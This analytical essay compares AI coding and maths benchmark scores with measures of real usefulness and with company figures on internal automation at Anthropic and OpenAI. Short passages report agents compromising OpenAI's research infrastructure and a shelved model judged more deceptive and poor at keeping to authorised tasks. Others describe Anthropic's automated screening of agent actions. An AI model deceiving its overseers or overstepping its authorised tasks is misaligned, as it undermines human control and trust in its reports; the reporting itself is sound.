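The test score grows by 20% in every case. If the share stays at half, the score is twice the usable rate, but both grow by 20%. The score still overstates the growth in points, since it gains 14 points and the usable rate gains only seven.

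METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, and calls this weak evidence that real usefulness is improving more slowly. But the difference would be about that large even if maintainers would have merged the same share of passing solutions from every model. Of the 95 problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, and a straight line fitted to the scores of all five models rises by about 28 points a year. The average score was about 56%, and the adjusted merge rate was 24 points lower, so maintainers would have merged around 57% of the solutions that passed. If that share had never changed, merge rates would have risen by about 16 points a year, 12 fewer than the scores, and METR's estimate of 9.6 is within half a standard error of 12.

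The trend isn't robust. When the analysis includes only models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than scores.

METR also converted both measures into time horizons, and these do seem to show the share falling.

| Model | 50% horizon by the tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
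|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

From the first model to the last, the horizon grew about twelvefold when measured by the tests and fourfold when measured by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns against reading a trend into this, because SWE-bench Verified has too narrow a range of task lengths and most of the horizons are extrapolations. The 50% threshold can also turn a modest difference in merge rates into a sevenfold difference in horizons. If maintainers merged exactly half of the passing patches at every task length, a model could never get more than 50% of its patches merged, so its horizon would be close to zero however well it did on the tests.

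So the best evidence is compatible with a constant share, but that evidence ends in September 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the share may have risen or fallen.

### FrontierCode

The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented the first version in *Introducing FrontierCode* in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants.

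Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers, or faults for which a maintainer would reject the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points, some of which are for minor criteria such as style. The grading programs run the usual tests and check that the patch stays within scope. They also run the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where a meaningful test should fail. One language model grades readability, and another adapts the project's tests to the names the agent used, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

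One task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to use the function for the first line of a long warning and print the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where the new function sends its messages, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this split a blocker.

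Opus 4.8 scored highest in June, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50.

In version 2.0, from October, Cognition drew on 55% more repositories and added 43% more blockers. The model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than in version 1.1. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

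Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is the lowest possible share of its patches that clear every blocker, not the share that maintainers would merge. Blocked patches earn nothing, and no patch can earn more than full marks. If the passing patches earned 85% of the points on average, for example, 58% of patches would have passed.

A perfect score is also more than most human contributors would achieve. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches their own projects had already merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. In one case, an agent found a security hole in the accepted code.

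FrontierCode comes closer than SWE-bench Verified to measuring what matters to a software team, but it still only approximates it, because programs and language models apply the criteria that maintainers wrote. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. It has published three versions since June, with different tasks or standards, so the scores can't yet show whether the usable share of agents' work is rising.

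### Why developers misjudge their own speed

In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but it had added 19%, an error of 39 percentage points.

Developers have trouble judging how much AI speeds up their work, because after finishing a task with AI they never see how long it would have taken without it. The answer also depends on which tasks they have in mind. The speedup is larger for the work they do now than for the work they would have done without AI, because people take on new tasks where AI is fast.

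METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, trying to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might, for example, spend an hour with an agent on a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. If the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the speed-up is tenfold but the gain in value is twofold.

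Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may be overcorrecting or doing different work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also bias the answers upward, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

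If people overestimate by the same factor every year, their answers could still show the trend. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. An increase is plausible, and METR's trials also suggest one. But respondents gave all three figures in one sitting, so the 2025 figure relies on memory, and the developers METR timed in the spring of 2025 were slower with AI.

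### What code volume leaves out

Instead of asking for opinions, companies can count code, for instance in lines, patches or commits (saved changes). These counts are accurate. According to METR, Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits on the code-sharing site GitHub by February 2026. This measures how widely people use the tool, but not how much the code is worth. The next section covers counts from AI companies.

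An agent can produce more lines because its code is worse. It might copy a function instead of reusing it, or rewrite files nobody asked it to touch. FrontierCode penalises these unrequested rewrites, which would count as extra output if output were measured in lines.

Counting patches also ignores the time people spend reviewing them. If a maintainer takes 20 minutes to review each patch and rejects half, every merged patch requires 40 minutes of review. If the share of acceptable patches rises to 80%, review time per merged patch falls to 25 minutes. That would be a large gain for the project, but neither the number of patches submitted nor a test score would reflect it.

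Then there is the work that isn't coding. The O'Reilly article argues that writing code was never the bottleneck in software. METR (2026) gives a formula that shows how much this matters for researchers, who also have to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the gain in the researcher's total output, β the share of time that went to coding before AI, and g the speed-up in coding. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code can stand in for other work. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, and each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Suppose that coding took half the researcher's time and that AI makes it three times as fast. If the researcher then divides the time in the best way, the model behind the formula gives these results:

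| σ | Time now spent on coding | Code produced | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 1 | 50% | 3× | 1.7× |
| 2 | 75% | 4.5× | 2× |

(At σ = 1, the formula is taken as its limit, g^β.) In the last row, the researcher writes four and a half times as much code and gets twice as much done. In the first row, total output could at most double, even if coding took no time. METR doesn't know which value of σ fits AI research, so it tries a range. Without knowing σ, nobody can convert a count of code into a gain in output.

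Records of how people use agents don't settle the question either. METR's Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff working with Claude Code, but only to estimate an upper bound on the productivity gain. A transcript shows what the agent did, but not whether the person would have done the task without it.

### Ahead of useful work, then behind it

The level of scores on coding benchmarks that rely on automated tests has overstated how well models do useful work. In early 2025, models that could solve around half of SWE-bench Verified slowed experienced developers down, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. The gap seems to persist outside coding tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top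 of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Scores and useful work grew at roughly the same relative rate through 2025. The merge study is consistent with a constant ratio between them. METR's ten returning developers went from losing time with AI to apparently saving it in a year when the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about half to over three quarters. Neither result is precise, but both make it unlikely that the rise in scores was mostly an illusion.

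By 2026, SWE-bench Verified probably lagged behind capability progress, because its faulty tests left scores almost no room to rise. Yet in METR's November pilot, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, a model from February of the same year. The pilot covered only one task, so it is weak evidence for the size of the improvement. Measuring how much the improvement carries over to code that projects accept would require repeating the merge study with the same maintainers and agents from late 2026.

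## Company records of internal automation

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish records of how much of their own work AI does. The records cover far more work than METR's trials, including work with models that outsiders can't use. But they have no control group, and the companies decide what to count.

### Anthropic's code counts

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. From July to September, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes both figures from the updated prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

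"Wrote" means Claude produced the text of the code. An engineer may still have chosen the task, explained the approach and rejected earlier attempts. Claude's share of the work could therefore be much smaller than its 90% share of the code.

A share like this also saturates, as benchmark scores do. At 90%, Claude writes nine lines for each line a person writes, and at 98% it writes 49. Claude's output relative to people's could therefore grow more than fivefold while the share rises by eight percentage points.

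The share also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May. According to The Decoder, that figure covers production code, and the figure for all code is over 90%. The 90% in the prospectus could therefore be a substantial rise since the spring if it covers production code, or hardly any rise if it covers all code.

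The volume figures are just as hard to compare. Anthropic had earlier reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A rise from 8 times to 45 times would be more than a fivefold increase in one quarter. Some of that increase may be real, but the first figure measures merged code, the second measures contributed code per engineer, and their baselines differ.

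Two figures in the prospectus are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of a volume 45 times the 2024 level, the other 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024, and engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more by hand. For the human part to be no larger than the whole 2024 output, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. "Over 90%" allows for this, but one figure may instead count contributions while the other counts lines.

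### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's figure of 26% comes closer to measuring who does the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

Anthropic rates AI involvement in its internal AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, compares the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, over 90% was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

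To produce these numbers, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Having one Claude model check another is better than no check, but both may make the same mistakes, such as accepting an agent's own account of having finished a job. Written records may also overstate AI's contribution, because agents log everything they do, while a researcher who drops a bad idea in conversation leaves no record. And 26% of the categories represents 26% of the hours only if Anthropic weighted the categories by time.

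The growth in the share of work Claude leads is more striking than its level. IT之家 gives the share as under 1% in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives 1% in March. A lenient judge would have inflated both the early and late figures, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. But the cut-off between "collaborates" and "leads" can exaggerate it. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks in February but needed one correction on each, a modest improvement would have moved all of them to "leads" within months.

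"People only supervise" needs qualifying, because most of the supervision is automated. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters. Software screens every action before an agent takes it, and that month it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Engineers presumably also check some of their own agents' work.

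### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

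These figures measure input, so an agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than in any month since it began tracking this in January 2025, but it notes that it also had more computing power.

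OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the kind of research work it supported. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Less direct evidence comes from technical support, where researchers now post fewer questions in a main channel and one team has stopped holding help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions, so agents are probably answering them.

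OpenAI's most useful measure is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier judged success from records of the work, and success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also left out cases where the classifier was uncertain, which probably favours tasks with clear results, such as code that either runs or fails.

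OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal and judged the result itself. The frequent human interventions don't contradict its claim, since the definition includes human direction. They would matter much more for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

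The need for steering may also explain some very low estimates of what agents do alone. Naam's comparison of time horizons implies that OpenAI put the horizon at about 12 minutes, and Google at about 9, for 80% reliability on real work inside the company. An agent with a short horizon when working alone can still help finish an eight-hour task if someone occasionally corrects it.

### The bottleneck formula

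Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. Suppose a project used to take one year, and that a share p of that time went to work that AI now does s times faster. That work takes p/s of a year, the rest still takes 1 − p, and so

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that gets faster | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
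|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15× | 1.31× | 1.35× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.3× | 10× |

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the overall speedup would be at most 1.35 times. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup would be 5.3 times. The 10% that AI doesn't speed up would then take 53% of the new total time, so further speeding up the automated part would help less and less.

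The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

The table illustrates a limit and does not estimate how much faster Anthropic works. The p in the formula is a share of the time that work took before AI, which neither the 26% nor the 90% measures. The other 74% of Anthropic's work also takes less time than before, since Claude collaborates on most of it. Suppose AI makes 26% of the work ten times faster and another 64% one and a half times faster, with no effect on the last 10%. The total speedup would be 1/(0.026 + 0.427 + 0.1), or 1.8, which is above the supposed limit of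 1.35.

The formula also assumes that a project needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, as METR's formula for a researcher's output does at σ = 0. But a researcher who can't decide which of five designs is best may have an agent build and test all five. At σ = 1, making 26% of the work ten times faster gives a gain of 10^0.26, or 1.8, even if nothing else gets faster.

Whether the bottleneck eases depends largely on whether AI can take over the judgment. In June Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. It had also compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a real improvement on one of the hardest parts of research to automate, but choosing the next step is a much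 smaller decision than choosing what to research.

### From more code to faster progress

METR's Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to estimate the rise in a researcher's total output. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone more than doubled output, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

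METR's formula shows why the answer is so high. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code means a gain of 8 at σ = 0, 2.8 at σ = 1 and 2.9 at σ = 2. For the 45-fold figure, the gains are 45, 6.7 and 12.

Nobody who has looked closely at Anthropic reports gains nearly that large. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its own August risk report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that the company doesn't yet believe AI has doubled the pace.

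METR studied the question inside Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which agrees well with the risk report.

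| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer, July to September 2026 | over 45 |
| Code merged per day, April to June 2026 | 8 |
| Staff's own estimate of their output | about 4 |
| Pace of model improvement, by METR's estimate | about 2 |

The multiples have different baselines, but they are smaller for measures that more directly reflect improvement in the models. The staff estimate comes from a poll of 130 employees. METR has noted that surveys generally find larger productivity gains than field experiments do, so the estimate may well be too high.

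The 45-fold figure can be accurate and still fit with a doubling, because much of the new code may be wordier or less valuable than the old. Anthropic conceded in June that even the eightfold figure overstated the productivity gain. Researchers who produce three times as much also may not improve the models three times as fast, because they have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

Doubling the pace would still be an enormous change. If it lasted, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's estimate is the best available evidence on internal automation, because METR saw records that outsiders can't and looked at the pace of improvement directly. But it covers only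 one company and applies to the well-specified tasks on which benchmarks already do best.

### Models held back from release

Companies can use a model internally before they sell it, and they may never sell it in the same form. Anthropic began a very limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. It later introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* describes as the same model with different restrictions. Fable 5 refuses prompts about security, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and is designed to give worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Tests of Fable 5 on AI research will therefore underestimate the underlying model's ability to do the work that matters most for internal automation.

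OpenAI has held models back for safety reasons. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Computing for Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59.2% the following week, but computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that total computing fell by about 2%. Restrictions on one model may therefore delay its release without much slowing the company's other research.

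OpenAI released Astra in early September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company dropped the October release of its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

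If every model came out four months after it was ready, a chart of public scores would have the same slope as a chart of internal ones, shifted by four months. A changing delay distorts that slope. Suppose capability rises steadily, and the best public model is two months behind the best internal one at the start of a year and five months behind at the end. The public then sees nine months of progress in twelve, and the slope looks 25% too low. If the gap shrinks back to two months over the next three months, the public sees six months of progress in three and may conclude that AI has suddenly accelerated.

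An autumn with few releases is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, especially just after companies have tightened their standards. It isn't evidence of hidden progress either, because a company might withhold a model for being dangerous, unreliable or too expensive to run, and outsiders can rarely check which. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it considered the model unfit for release, but not how much more the model could do than Astra.

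According to the prospectus, even Anthropic might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it has happened, because its data on the speed of development arrive with a delay.

### What the companies stand to gain or lose

Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in showing that Claude can do AI research. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic tells investors that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A figure like 45 times is evidence that the plan is working.

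False figures would be risky, however. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contains a false statement of an important fact or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Wilful falsehoods can be crimes. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

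The legal risk makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the 90% or the 45, but it does much less to prevent a flattering choice of measure. A company can count lines of code accurately and still let readers assume that research has sped up by the same factor. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) shows how easily the meaning shifts. Its headline applies the 90% to Claude's own code, but the prospectus gives that figure for the whole company's code.

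Anthropic says in its prospectus that it could "imminently" reach its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It bases this forecast on internal estimates and on expectations about future models, not current ones. The forecast will excite some investors, but it is also a warning, and companies have a legal reason to warn about anything that might go wrong. It should therefore be read differently from a description of current progress. It doesn't contradict the August risk report, which described the pace at the time.

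The risk report may also be biased, but in the opposite direction. Saying that research has doubled in speed could bring calls for tighter safeguards, so a company might prefer a cautious estimate in a risk report and an impressive one for investors. Neither company has treated the acceleration purely as good news. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown when the company published its figures.

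Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have, and to let them monitor figures such as the 26%. The evaluators could have people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and check whether the February and August tasks differed as much as the index suggests.

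## Results achieved outside benchmarks

Outsiders can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, whereas they have to take most of the companies' figures on internal automation on trust. Between September and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the companies released Lean versions of the best-known proofs. The models can't have memorised the solutions, because nobody had published any.

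### FrontierMath scores and the dates of the proofs

If benchmarks track capability, FrontierMath should have given some warning. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, expected a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. A correction to the test explains part of the difference. Epoch AI released a second version in June after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and scores rose for all models, according to Digital Applied (2026). If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old version was 58%. Todd's 32% then meant solving about 55% of the sound problems, which is still far below what the best model achieved.

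Scores rose fast on Tier 4, the test's hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions. But over two runs GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had held back and only three of the other 28, so access doesn't explain its score. Tech Jack Solutions reports a score of 48% for a Google DeepMind system in May 2026. Around that time, bettors on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* saw a 4% chance of 90% or more by the end of the year, but Astra scored 97.6% in September.

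| Date | Best reported Tier 4 score | Open problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 13% | |
| May 2026 | 48% | Erdős unit distance conjecture (OpenAI) |
| 3 September | 97.6% | |
| 8 September | | Navier–Stokes blowup (OpenAI) |
| 6 October | | Unique Games Conjecture (OpenAI) |
| 20 November | | Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) |
| 23 November | | VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic, then OpenAI) |
| 24 November | | Exponent of matrix multiplication (OpenAI) |

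The rising scores did predict that AI would start solving open problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, from early 2026, said this was likely to happen soon, since AI had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to solving problems meant for top experts in about 18 months. The inference was less obvious then than it looks now. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that success in mathematical olympiads need not carry over to research, because olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. The same caution applies to Tier 4, whose problems are also puzzles with known answers.

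Benchmark scores were of little use for predicting how far AI would get, or how soon. According to the count at systems-analysis.ru, Astra had solved all but one of the private problems in Tier 4, so even a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could have solved at most one more. OpenAI also used an unreleased model for Navier–Stokes, and charts of public scores don't include that model.

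Experts who knew about the scores were surprised too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In the matrix result, OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows as a power of n with an exponent of exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

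Partial results gave a better warning in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that, apart from some easily described exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt in August that failed to prove the hypothesis, although Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

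By mid-October AI had also proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the full proof came out asked whether it was still several years away. He advised against being sure, because AI had already shown that no nontrivial zero lies more than 3/8 from the critical line, whereas mathematicians had previously known only that the distance was less than 1/2. Such signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, since mathematicians had been improving partial results on the hypothesis for a century without getting close to a proof.

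### What the proofs establish

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's earlier results on open problems as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. The evidence for this is now very strong. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, released 17.4 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on them, so an error could survive only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs. People must still confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, but this is far less work than reading the proof.

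It is harder to tell how much of a proof is new. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving a whole class of notoriously difficult problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz found the model's paper impossible to read without AI help, but she also found that it introduces a completely new construction, which is good evidence that the model did more than recombine published ideas.

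The Navier–Stokes proof draws more on earlier work. By 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to make fluid speeds grow without limit in a related set of equations, but their method needed an irregular outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. AI completed a last step that people had not managed, but that step was much smaller than the problem's 90-year history suggests.

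Humans may also have been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis on their own. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

A customer usually gives a model one task and gets one answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, on 1 September, the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Prize problems. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth fluid motion never breaks down, while others tried to prove that it can.

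About 100 agents first solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and switched to a better version of the model when one became available. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Credit for the result remains in dispute because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models.

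If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, equal to about a century of continuous work by one agent. They wrote some 130 billion tokens, about 130,000 times the usual token budget for a FrontierMath problem. Each agent wrote only 13 million tokens on average, so the unusual part was the number of agents and their coordination. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives as putting the cost in the "millions of dollars". The median OpenAI researcher uses roughly $600 of computing a day and would take 5,000 days to spend $3 million at that rate.

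The run is weak evidence of how often such an effort would succeed. OpenAI announced no solution to the other prize problems, but it had taken agents off them, so those attempts don't count as full failures.

A system that is usually wrong can also produce a proof. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one correct proof (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and a proof checker will find it. Without a checker, about three of the 300 answers would still be correct, but the user couldn't tell which.

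### Games and elliptic curves

AI can also do checkable work without thousands of agents. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of commercial video games by writing new code, converting it into machine code and comparing the result with the original program. This used to take volunteer teams years. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI for it, and the site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, 2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because the comparison is automatic.

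This case is better evidence of spread than Navier–Stokes, because hobbyists are getting the results, rather than staff at an AI company. But the comparison doesn't test whether the new code is readable. Converting source code into machine code normally discards the names and comments that explain it, so an agent can produce code that matches perfectly but is hard to maintain.

The second case is a puzzle in cryptography. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects data sent over the internet, rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected a backdoor. People looking for the seeds' source had followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model took under half an hour to find the real source,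 an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

Anyone can run that generator from the same starting time and check whether it produces the seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a chance match is practically impossible. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. The speed is impressive, but Anthropic announced a success, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar puzzles Claude has failed to solve.

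In all these cases, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Results on METR's two tasks that need judgment also suggest slower progress on such work.

### The Fields medallists' letter

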